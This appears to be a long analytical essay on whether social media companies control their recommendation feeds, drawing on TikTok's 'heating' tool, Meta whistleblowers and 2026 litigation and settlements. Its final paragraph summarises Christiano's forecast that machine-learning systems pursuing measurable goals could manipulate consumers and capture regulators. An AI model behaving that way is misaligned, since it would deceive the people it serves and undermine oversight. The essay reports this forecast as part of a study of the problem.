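Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) reported that TikTok's staff could promote individual videos by hand, a practice the company called heating. Employees enter the number of views they want a video to get, and the system keeps showing it until it reaches that number, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Heating gives even more direct control than Musk's multiplier, because the employee sets the view count itself.

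TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that heated (boosted) videos made up 1% to 2% of all daily views, according to an internal document called the "MINT Heating Playbook". TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands. Leow (2023), in *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret 'Heating' Button To Make Any Video Viral*, reports that some employees also used it for personal interests. Heating gave managers precise control, but they didn't monitor closely enough how staff used it.

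TikTok confirmed the practice, telling Forbes that some US employees could boost videos to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators to the TikTok community", according to The Verge's *TikTok confirms that its own employees can decide what goes viral*. Replying to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023), a spokesperson added that only a few people could approve boosts in the United States, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in users' main feeds.

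One percentage is a share of views and the other is a share of videos, so both can be correct. If they describe the same feeds, one in 50,000 videos was heated, and together those videos received 1% to 2% of all views, or 500 to 1,000 times their proportional share. A tool for choosing which videos succeed would be expected to boost only a few, so TikTok's small figure doesn't show that heating was negligible.

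### Reach and social effects

All these orders concerned who would see a post. Changing what people think or do is much harder, and there is only weak evidence that executives could produce the social effects they wanted. Meta wanted less hostility over politics and fewer accusations against Facebook, but complaints about misinformation increased and its reputation didn't change. Musk could have his tweets shown to more people but couldn't make people interested in them. Shortly before the Super Bowl, he had fired an engineer who told him that his views were falling partly because interest in him had declined. Even with a smaller boost in place, one of his tweets got 118.4 million impressions and the next got 49.9 million.

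A defender of the owner-control reading can reasonably say that this standard is too high. A newspaper's owner can't predict how a front-page story will affect an election either, but we still hold the owner responsible for the front page. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction, and an owner doesn't need to know the size of such an effect to want it. But the cases give little support to Zuboff's stronger idea that firms can shape behaviour with near certainty.

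### Competition with TikTok

In 2026 a former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, said his team had been reducing borderline content, which includes misogyny and conspiracy theories, until senior management told them to stop limiting such posts when users were engaging with them. He said the order was intended to raise engagement because Meta was losing to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he told the BBC. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believed, reported directly to Zuckerberg.

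Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims, including that it deliberately amplified harm for profit, and pointed to its policies and its investment in safety. Tim is a single anonymous source, and the BBC gives no figure for how much more borderline content people saw. But he was on the team that received the order, which makes him a better witness than a passing commenter on Workplace. The effect was foreseeable. As Cunningham and colleagues note, Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what is allowed, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

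The BBC's other evidence concerns Reels, the short-video product that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, the former Meta researcher, shared an internal paper that compared comments on Reels with comments on posts in Instagram's main feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech 19%, and violence and incitement 7%. These figures are relative, so if 4 in every 1,000 comments in the main feed were bullying or harassment, 7 in every 1,000 would be on Reels.

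Motyl thought Meta had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards, and the figures are consistent with that. They don't measure the effect of the order Tim described, which was about posts and not comments. Reels might also attract more abuse because it shows people videos by strangers, whom they may be more willing to insult.

Motyl also said safety staff needed the agreement of the Reels teams before they could introduce a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". According to the BBC, Meta put 700 staff on expanding Reels. Another former senior employee said the company refused safety teams two specialists in child protection and ten people to work on elections. The comparison is a little unfair, since building a new product takes far more people than adding to an existing team, and it leaves out the safety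 staff Meta already employed.

Competition limits executives' willingness to change a ranking system more than their ability to change it. If Meta had restricted borderline videos and TikTok had not, some users might have left for TikTok and seen the same material there. Tim remembered colleagues looking for an extra 2% or 3% of revenue for the next quarter, and an executive under that kind of pressure may feel unable to change the ranking even with full technical control over it.

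Zuckerberg had more freedom than most chief executives, though. He held most of the voting shares, so investors unhappy about the stock price couldn't remove him. He had also accepted lower usage to reduce political content, although politics was a small part of the feed and TikTok threatened the whole business. Giving up safeguards may not have helped Meta compete for long either, since users in Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms were less active after two years. Brandon Silverman, whose company Facebook had bought in 2016, told the BBC that when Zuckerberg sensed a competitor, "there's no amount of money that is too much". Competition can explain the rush to build Reels, but it doesn't explain well the refusal of twelve safety staff, who would have cost very little next to the 700.

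## Court records on what firms knew and declined to study

In 2023 more than 40 US state attorneys general sued Meta, claiming it had designed its platforms to addict young people. A senior Meta researcher called their allegations "somewhat hard to refute" in an internal message that a jury later saw, according to MLex. Users and school districts have brought thousands of similar suits, some of them also against TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube. The cases have made internal research and messages public, and in 2026 Meta's executives had to explain under oath what their feeds were designed to do.

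The plaintiffs blamed endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, "like" counts and beauty filters as well as ranking, and the verdicts as reported don't separate the harm done by ranking from that done by the other features.

### Knowledge, deception and negligence

Courts had to decide what the companies knew about harm to young users, whether they misled the public about it, and whether they designed their products negligently. A jury can answer all three questions without deciding whether a company could predict what its ranking system would do.

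A deception claim depends on whether a company's public statements matched what it knew when it made them. Suppose a company changes its ranking, learns from a survey a year later that some teenagers sleep worse, and keeps telling parents that the product is harmless. It has deceived the parents even if nobody could have predicted the survey's result.

In a negligence case, a jury decides whether a reasonably careful company would have acted differently. Ignorance is a poor defence, because a careful company might have tested its product before giving it to children. A jury could find a company negligent because it didn't understand its own ranking system. Such a verdict would support the view that firms had partly lost control of these systems.

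The plaintiffs focused on design partly because of Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In the Los Angeles case, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the law does not automatically cover claims about product design (Thubron, *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff could then argue that recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay work like a defective product when a company tunes them to maximise children's engagement.

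*Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (KIOS, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury concluded the companies had deliberately built addictive apps and that executives knew it. But a company can know what keeps people scrolling and still fail to foresee how publishers will respond to a new ranking formula, as Facebook apparently did in 2018.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

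The Los Angeles plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. On 25 March the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. It did not order any change to a feed. Meta and Google both said they would appeal. Meta called teen mental health "profoundly complex", and Google objected that YouTube is not a social media site. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

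New Mexico has won two cases against Meta. In the first, about child safety, a jury found on 24 March that the company had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The Jerusalem Post reported that in August, after the state had called Meta's platforms a public nuisance, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address teenagers' mental health. The two awards total $942 million. The court also ordered new safeguards, including age verification and time limits, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*.

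The second New Mexico verdict, in September, was mainly about privacy. Jurors found over 43 million violations of consumer protection law, most prominently in Facebook's statements to users about protecting their data before and after the Cambridge Analytica breach. The state asked for the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or about $215 billion in total, and the judge scheduled a hearing on penalties for 1 October. New Mexico is also seeking an injunction against similar practices.

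The jury rejected the part of that case closest to ranking. New Mexico claimed that Facebook had favoured certain accounts and let violent or inaccurate content proliferate. KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* reports that jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. They were judging the company's statements, so their decision doesn't show that Facebook had the spread of such content under control. After the verdict, Meta's spokesman said it had a First Amendment right to manage its platforms "in a way we believe best serves the interests of our community". A company can have the right to choose how its feed works without being able to predict the results.

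The largest case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook young users and of misleading consumers about safety. The jury's verdict would have been only advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision. On 26 August Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly all the states. The judge suspended the trial and entered the consent judgment the same day, according to the Daily Journal. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

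The settlement also ended Tennessee's trial in Nashville, which had begun on 27 July (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*). Meta had started presenting its defence less than a week before the settlement. Neither case therefore produced a finding on whether Meta had broken the law, and they add mainly documents and testimony to the evidence about ranking.

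Published figures for the settlement differ. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports about $12.7 billion in guaranteed payments over ten years and another $5.3 billion that depends largely on whether other major platforms adopt similar protections. New Jersey's attorney general announced a minimum of $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. A separate agreement with Texas may explain the difference, since AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) adds the two deals together to reach about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement, and the suits by individual users and school districts continue.

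### What the settlement changes in the feed

The settlement changes a good deal about how teenagers will use Facebook and Instagram, but very little about how the software ranks posts.

| Part of the product | Terms for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps unless a parent allows more |
| Night use | Most of both apps blocked from midnight to 6 am by default |
| Notifications | Most silenced at night and during school hours |
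| "Like" counts | Hidden |
| Autoplay | Stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | Available if the teenager chooses it, or as a default set by a parent |
| Personalised recommendations and main-feed ranking | Meta may keep them |
| Age checks | Stronger technology, with error targets and outside audits |

Meta's agreement to these terms is evidence that it expects to be able to carry them out. That is unsurprising for a time limit or a hidden counter, which work the same way whatever the models have learned. The chronological feed is more relevant to ranking, but Meta had already given one to randomly chosen users during the 2020 election, so it was already known to be able to do this. An order to cut posts about extreme dieting to a set share of teenagers' feeds would have tested Meta's control better, because Meta would have had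 to steer its ranking towards a measurable result. Meta did agree to keep strengthening its restrictions on content about eating disorders, self-harm and bullying, but the published summaries give no such target.

The rules on age checks do include numerical goals, such as for how often the software mistakes a minor for an adult. In Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, praised that part of the agreement for its measurement and independent testing. He objected that elsewhere the settlement "allows Meta to define harm" and does not deal with the effects of recommendations. An auditor can check a person's age, but people disagree about which posts are harmful, and the states may have preferred terms they could enforce. The lack of a numerical target for recommendations therefore doesn't prove that Meta is unable to meet one.

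The chronological feed may have little effect if few teenagers turn it on. Parents can turn it on for them, but the judge worried about teenagers whose parents are unable or unwilling to monitor their accounts. Meta's compliance may also need watching. During the Oakland trial, lawyers showed jurors an internal document whose writer said the company sometimes complied with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, said several times he didn't remember whether he had written it. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years.

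### Testimony about Instagram's goals

Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, opened Meta's defence in Tennessee on 20 August. *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* (Salvatore, 2026) describes that day's witness as the executive responsible for the algorithm. Lyons denied that Instagram tunes its algorithm to maximise time spent, saying the company tunes it "to drive value for people". According to MLex, her reason was that maximising time would make Instagram's advertising less lucrative. She also testified that protecting children protects Meta's profits.

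Lyons testified for the defence, but her testimony fits the owner-control reading rather well. She described a company that knows its algorithm's goal and chose it for business reasons. But staff still have to translate "value" into weights, which went badly with MSI. Her account is also compatible with the former Meta vice president's claim, in Los Angeles, that even the company's own experts don't understand how its algorithms work.

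Four days later, Instagram's top data scientist told the same jury that the company aimed to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their total time, although he admitted that time had been rising (Salvatore, 2026, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). A session is roughly one visit to the app. If a teenager goes from 8 five-minute visits a day to 12 four-minute visits, sessions rise by 50% and the average visit gets shorter, but total time rises from 40 minutes to 48. A company can therefore truthfully say that it doesn't aim to maximise time while pursuing a goal that increases it.

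On cross-examination, Lyons faced questions about "Teen Fundamentals", a colleague's 2020 research presentation. She told the jury that Meta knew some teenagers were using Instagram more than they wanted and responded by building tools to give teenagers and parents more control, according to MLex (2026). Such tools leave the ranking unchanged and rely on users to limit their own use.

Instagram's "take a break" safety feature prompts people to stop after scrolling for a while. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team, testified in Oakland that his team had argued for turning it on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default. The team didn't get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products. Zuckerberg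 had set a similar condition for the wider downstream MSI fix in 2020. AP's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* reports that Meta made the feature a default for teenagers in 2024. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, complained that the states' lawyer was focusing on the low use of a single safety feature when the company had launched many.

Béjar, the states' first witness, said of Zuckerberg, "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Béjar said the break tool was "designed to fail" because it wasn't the default and users could easily ignore it, a criticism that applies better to the version before 2024. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*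 that Béjar said Meta tied pay to keeping children online.

Under cross-examination, Béjar acknowledged that Meta employs hundreds of people on safety, including some he considered well qualified. He said that he hadn't worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company and that, as a contractor, he had lacked access to some resources. His evidence is therefore stronger on how Meta set its priorities than on what Zuckerberg personally knew by 2021. The remark about moving mountains in months is about getting changes made, and it doesn't imply that Zuckerberg could foresee how users would react to them.

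### Chosen ignorance

A company's ignorance is chosen when it could have learned something but decided not to. The court records contain several possible examples, and the evidence of a deliberate choice is much stronger in some than in others.

NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* draws on employees' depositions, filed by lawyers in March 2026, that include testimony about why TikTok did not survey users' ages. In 2018, soon after merging with the video app Musical.ly, TikTok wanted to know the demographics of its US users. Adam Wang, then head of TikTok Live, and Alex Zhu, then TikTok's president, discussed a survey. Wang confirmed in testimony that they had noted that offering "elementary school" as an answer was "definitely violating COPPA", the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts collecting data from children under 13. The survey therefore left out questions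 that could point to users' ages. The court documents also show that TikTok avoided age surveys because it might have to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission.

A survey would have been cheap and easy. The obstacle was legal, since a company that learns it has users under 13 may have to get their parents' consent or remove them. TikTok's spokesman called the citations in NPR's story "clearly cherry-picked at the behest of trial lawyers", a defence Meta has also used. No jury has yet weighed these depositions. TikTok does ask for a date of birth, and says it analyses account data to detect false ones. But a ranking system can't reliably keep unsuitable videos from children if the company avoids identifying them.

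Béjar described a similar policy at Meta. He testified that the company had technology to flag potentially millions of users it suspected were under 13, but followed a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. Béjar, a critic of Meta, said it did so because this would bring in more profit in the long run. He also said there were "no goals, no metrics" for checking those users' ages. Meta had already been using artificial intelligence to look for people who lied about their age, so it had some knowledge of the problem.

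A public audit that Facebook researchers proposed in autumn 2018 bears more directly on feeds. It was to cover features that might contribute to compulsive use, including autoplay, notifications of "likes" and endless scrolling. Duffy describes the plan in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. The researchers hypothesised that some features could "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and leave people feeling manipulated or dependent. They wanted outside experts to take part, and one they suggested was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who had become a prominent critic of the industry. Employees worried that he might propose changes that Facebook's product teams wouldn't accept.

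A separate document on how to present the audit listed possible benefits, such as better user wellbeing and a chance to "preempt any regulations". It also listed a possible loss of engagement. Meta never carried out the audit. The published documents don't show who dropped it or why, so the worries about Harris and engagement are only plausible reasons.

Meta's spokeswoman, Liza Crenshaw, replied that the company had done other research on the subject, which informed parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers. In May 2019 it published one such study, a survey of 20,000 users. About 3% of US users had what the researchers called "problematic use", meaning they felt they lacked control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. It was most common among teenagers and young adults. The researchers recommended making it easier to take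 breaks and considering fewer notifications.

This reply partly answers the charge. Three percent is three million people for every 100 million US users, and publishing that figure suggests the company was not avoiding all knowledge of the problem. But the survey measured how common the problem was, while the audit would have examined which features contributed to it. Someone deciding whether to change the feed needs to know which features those are. In his deposition for New Mexico, Zuckerberg disputed that his products are addictive, saying "it's not how I think they work". The audit might have shown whether he was right. He added that he wanted Meta to understand such problems so that it could improve them.

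According to the plaintiffs in court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who deactivated Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company then ended the study without publishing the results. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

That objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a company that wanted an answer could have tried a better design. The study also couldn't have revealed much about ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose its groups, messages and notifications along with the ranked feed. The chronological-feed experiment that Meta ran with outside academics later that year was a much better test of ranking, and it shows that the company has not refused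 all research that might embarrass it.

Filings newly unredacted in October 2026 made further allegations against Meta. Atkins (2026) reported for Law360 that the company had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health and had set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. Trying to discredit a critic is public relations, and Meta may have sincerely believed that Haidt was wrong. The refusals to do research matter more here, but managers ordinarily turn down badly designed studies. A refusal is chosen ignorance only if the study was good and Meta rejected it because of what it might find. When courts released earlier batches of internal documents in the Northern California litigation, Meta and the other companies said the documents gave a misleading picture of their safety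 efforts.

A company that skipped the audit may not know which features cause compulsive use, but it is responsible for that ignorance because part of it comes from the company's own decision. Neither simple reading fits such cases well. On the owner-control reading, executives know what their system does and accept the harm. On the partial-loss-of-control reading, they don't know because the problem is difficult, for example because many models interact or because publishers react to the system.

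A company that declines to study a feature when it is new may later be unable to get a clear answer, even if it wants one. For example, an experiment that removes endless scrolling years after its launch can only test people whose habits have already formed, a problem that may also have affected Meta's 2020 election experiment.

The law gives companies mixed incentives to do research. Deception claims make research risky, because nobody can prove that a company concealed a finding it never made. But in a negligence case, a jury can blame a company for failing to find out what a careful one would have learned. Tennessee's lawyers built much of their case on Meta's own research, which might lead a cautious executive to conclude that the company should do less of it.

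Meta's decision not to do the research also weakens a defence it has used in court. A safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was no evidence so far of anything beyond "problematic use" (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). The proposed 2018 audit could not have diagnosed anyone with an addiction, since its proposers noted that Facebook addiction was not a recognised medical disorder. But it could have produced evidence about whether autoplay or endless scrolling made people's use harder to control. Because Meta never ran the audit, the lack of such evidence from it doesn't support the company's defence.

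## Arguments for owner control and for partial loss of control

Zuboff (2021), in the New York Times essay *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, cited Frances Haugen's documents as evidence of the damage that surveillance capitalism had done. She wrote that Facebook and similar companies "now control information flows and communication infrastructures across the world". In her view, this control depends on concentrated knowledge about people. Companies need that knowledge to build targeting algorithms, and they need targeting to curate what people see and to shape behaviour in their own interest. If the law restricted data extraction, she argued, they would lose both the ability and the financial reason to do this.

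### Zuboff on shaping behaviour

Zuboff set out the steps more fully in her 2022 article in the journal *Organization Theory*. Companies first collect huge amounts of data on behaviour, then gather the computers and scientists needed to learn from it. They then use that knowledge to change people's behaviour from a distance, through cues such as recommendations, rewards and comparisons with friends. She calls this "remote behavioral actuation". People often don't notice it, and nobody has to threaten them.

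Her main example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to a Channel 4 News investigation that she cites, the campaign held data on almost 200 million American voters and marked some of them, including 3.5 million Black citizens, for "deterrence". It then used Facebook advertisements to discourage these voters from voting, and Facebook staff worked inside the campaign. Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump".

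The turnout figures in her article don't establish that. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016. A Washington Post analysis put the fall at 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign was said to have concentrated its targeting, and at 4.3 points elsewhere. If the advertisements caused that whole difference, they account for about 1 point, and most of the fall has other causes. Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, for example. One point can decide a close state, but swing states also differ in how hard both parties campaign. In one Milwaukee precinct, only 206 of the 636 people marked for deterrence voted. But the campaign had chosen them using models of their attitudes and habits, so they may have been unlikely to vote anyway.

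An advertiser also writes its own message and chooses who sees it, while Facebook ranks posts that other people wrote. So even if the advertisements worked, Facebook might not be able to steer people by ranking their friends' posts.

Zuboff thinks Facebook can control how its users behave. She describes Mark Zuckerberg pounding an "algorithmic keyboard of humanity's collective behavior", so that anger is rewarded or ignored and publishers prosper or wither. Facebook certainly had such controls, since it could change the weight on the angry emoji or reduce politics in the feed. She also compares Facebook to "a planetary Skinner box", after the apparatus in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by rewarding behaviour he had chosen. But she cites the Polish parties' complaints about the 2018 ranking change as well. Facebook rewarded comments and reshares because it wanted more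 conversation among friends, and the parties say they responded by attacking their opponents more. If they are right, Facebook changed their behaviour in a way that nobody at the company had chosen.

### Radical indifference

Another part of Zuboff's theory doesn't require companies to be so skilful. She describes a company as having "radical indifference" to what its users say and do. It doesn't care whether a message is true or malicious, as long as people keep producing data it can use to predict what they will do next. Almost any content can sustain this cycle of engagement, data extraction, prediction and revenue. Such a company can cause a particular harm without intending or understanding it.

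She traces the engineering behind this to Claude Shannon, who worked out a mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Shannon treated the meaning of a message as irrelevant to the problem of transmitting it accurately. This made sense for a telephone line, which has to carry nonsense and important news equally well. Zuboff argues that Facebook applied the same "blindness by design" to human conversation because checking for truth would restrict the flow of data. She quotes a leaked memo by Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, which acknowledged that connecting people might lead to someone finding love or to someone dying in a terrorist attack. It called anything that connects more people more often "*de facto* good". (When the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and did not agree with it.)

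The idea that platforms are blind to content fits well with a formula that gives a hostile comment as many points as a friendly one, and with the former TikTok engineer's remark that every video was "just an ID" to his team. It fits the companies less well. Facebook trained models to recognise civic posts and to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and it employed people to reduce misinformation. The models made mistakes and executives rejected some of the staff's proposals, but a company blind to all content would not have trained such models or employed such staff.

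Zuboff's strongest evidence that Facebook can't overcome this blindness is the privacy engineers' memo that compared users' data to ink in a lake. She adds that the advertising models used 15,000 features, and that it took about 6,000 data tables to produce just one of them, which recorded whether a user had moved to another city. The engineers wrote that the data systems would need some "semantic awareness" of what they held, and that building this would take years. Zuboff concludes that Facebook can't do what regulators ask and can't admit it.

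This conclusion conflicts with her image of the keyboard. If Zuckerberg can showcase or sideline corrupt information at will, as she writes, Facebook can reduce it. The two passages could be reconciled if he controls the weights on comments and shares but the system has no weight for truth. But Zuboff also reports that Facebook staff had a proven way to limit the spread of deep reshares and that Zuckerberg turned it down. That remedy didn't require the software to understand the posts. She nevertheless writes that there is "no hope for post factum solutions" and calls for the abolition of large-scale data extraction. The privacy memo supports her pessimism about tracing data much better than her pessimism about ranking.

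### Evidence that could count against the theory

Zuboff writes that the story in Haugen's files was "predicted by the theory of surveillance capitalism". But the theory seems able to explain any file. If an executive rejects a safety measure, Zuboff can say he is obeying the economic imperative. If he accepts it, she can say that companies usually act only when the damage is bad enough to bring regulation or drive users away. She can explain a harm that staff foresaw by saying the company put profit first, and one they didn't foresee by saying the company was radically indifferent.

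A document supports one theory over another only if it would be more surprising under the other theory. Anna Stepanov's memo about Zuckerberg's refusal to widen a ranking fix is strong evidence against the idea that Facebook had no choice. It does little to support surveillance capitalism in particular, because anyone who thinks chief executives care about usage figures would have expected something similar.

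Evidence could contradict some parts of the theory. Zuboff says that indifference is an economic necessity, so a company that pays attention to content should lose by it. In Facebook's two-year test, users whose ranking lacked some of the quality terms ended up less active, so some attention to content was apparently good for business. Zuboff could answer that a company acting for this reason still doesn't care about its users. But then "indifference" describes only the motive, and a company that removed every harmful post to keep its customers would also count as radically indifferent.

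The records of the 2018 ranking change contradict the claim that companies can shape behaviour with near certainty. Facebook didn't foresee that the change would reduce its daily users in India, although it had strong reason to predict user retention well. The records are consistent with a weaker claim, that companies profit from influencing people in ways they only partly understand. This claim is very close to the partial-loss-of-control reading.

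### Critics of the persuasion claim

The claim that data gives companies power over behaviour has spread well beyond Zuboff. *Hype, financial narratives and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* (Törnberg, 2025) describes a body of critical scholarship that credits platforms with "unprecedented behavioral modification and control". Zuboff's book became an international bestseller, and Obama put it on his annual list of recommended books.

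Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, published a book-length reply to her in the online magazine OneZero on 26 August 2020. He announced it on his blog, Pluralistic, in *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), subtitled "Mind-control rays remain implausible". His main objection, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?*, is about evidence: critics rightly assume that technology companies lie about themselves, but believe what the companies tell advertisers about their powers of persuasion. Large advertising sales don't prove that the product works either, because advertisers might share a delusion or have nowhere else to go.

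Doctorow explains the companies' influence without any special power over the mind:

- Segmenting means finding people who are already receptive, as when a nappy company advertises to people who read about childcare. A politician can find voters who already agree with him in the same way.
- Deception means telling people lies, often about subjects they know little about. Targeting makes it easier to find desperate people for a fraudulent loan.
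- Domination means controlling what people see because they rarely look elsewhere. Google handles more than 86% of web searches, so if its top results give the wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge, most people who search will believe it.

He considers domination by far the most important and blames it on monopoly, which in his view produced surveillance capitalism. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that owners have lost control of ranking. A company that decides what appears at the top of the page has a great deal of power over what people know, even if it can't make them want anything. Elon Musk's boost for his own tweets fits this account, because it put them in front of more people but didn't make those people interested in them.

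Doctorow's account may underestimate how much ranking can persuade people, though. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the ranked feed changed some users' opinions. This effect was far weaker than mind control, but the feed did more than help those users find content that matched opinions they already held. Doctorow wrote in 2020, when there was much less evidence of this kind.

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel generalized the complaint in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims about its products but presents them as threats instead of promises, and so helps advertise what it attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Doctorow advises, lists a talk in which he called the mind-control claim "a kind of backhanded compliment" (EFF 2020). If people believe the claim, the companies' leaders may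 look evil but also look like geniuses, whereas Doctorow thinks they are "mediocre monopolists".

Claims of lost control can also flatter a company, because an algorithm too powerful for its makers to control sounds at least as impressive as one that can control people's minds. The records of failed controls describe much more ordinary problems, such as a score with no upper limit and a bug that engineers couldn't find for five months. A good argument for partial loss of control should rest on faults like these and needn't assume that the software is brilliant.

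However, a claim can be true even if it began as a salesman's boast. Doctorow and Vinsel give good reasons to demand independent tests of persuasion, and the results will differ between advertisements, search pages and feeds.

### Narayanan on what engineers can know

In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes a platform's control over its recommendations from its ability to predict their effects. He writes that a platform has "almost complete control over what to recommend a user", unlike a search engine, whose results have to match a query. But the effects also depend on how users and publishers react. He thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether people on Twitter are too negative or whether Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity, since each affects the other. He also thinks researchers are not close to fully observing and explaining these feedback loops.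 *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) likewise concludes that the interactions of adaptive algorithms with human behaviour "cannot yet be reliably predicted or assessed".

Narayanan's most concrete evidence is about which posts spread. In 2016, researchers tried to use a tweet's content and its author's record to predict how many retweets it would get. Their best model explained no more than half of the variation and was hardly better than one that ignored the content. It therefore could hardly predict which of an author's tweets would do well. Posts also differ greatly in reach. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median video.

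He also simulated demotion. Making people 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. This can happen if, for example, each person who sees a post passes it on to 1.2 new people on average. A 10% cut lowers that number to 1.08, which is still above 1, so the post can keep spreading until it runs out of people. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96. Below 1, the chain dies out, and the average total number of viewers for each initial viewer is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* is the number of new viewers per viewer.

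| Demotion | New viewers per viewer (*r*) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | Can keep spreading |
| 10% | 1.08 | Can keep spreading |
| 20% | 0.96 | About 25 viewers for each initial viewer |
| 30% | 0.84 | About 6 viewers for each initial viewer |

Engineers who knew *r* for a post could choose a strong enough demotion. But *r* depends on how people react to that post, which the 2016 model failed to predict. A demotion can therefore work as designed without the company knowing whether it will stop a particular rumour.

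*Why has it been so hard for tech firms to manage harmful behaviors from their recommender systems?*, a reply to Narayanan, objects that society can be predictable even when individual posts are not. Social scientists often can't predict a single case but can predict the pattern across a population very well. An insurer can't tell whose house will burn down, but it can estimate how many will. People worried about misinformation care mainly about the total, so failing to predict single tweets matters less to them than to a marketer.

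In tweets that Zuboff quotes, Samidh Chakrabarti, a former leader of Facebook's Civic team, wrote that a company that treats all engagement equally will "invariably amplify" misinformation and hate. He called this "so predictable that it is perhaps a natural law". He was writing with years of hindsight, but his point still limits how much Narayanan's evidence can excuse. A company may be unable to foresee which party in which country will turn negative, or how much, but once it knows that rewarding comments tends to favour provocation, it can at least expect trouble somewhere.

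### Measurable goals and competition

The general argument for loss of control starts from the difference between what an owner wants and what software can measure. Narayanan explains that a company may want revenue, contented users or even civic benefits, but these goals don't help ranking software choose between two posts for one person at one moment, because nobody can measure how such a small choice affects a person over years. Engagement data is available for every post, so the system uses engagement as a stand-in.

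The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He expects machine learning to make people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. He predicts that if companies use such systems to deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, they will eventually raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Christiano was forecasting the effects of much more capable software, so present-day feeds are at most an early and mild case.

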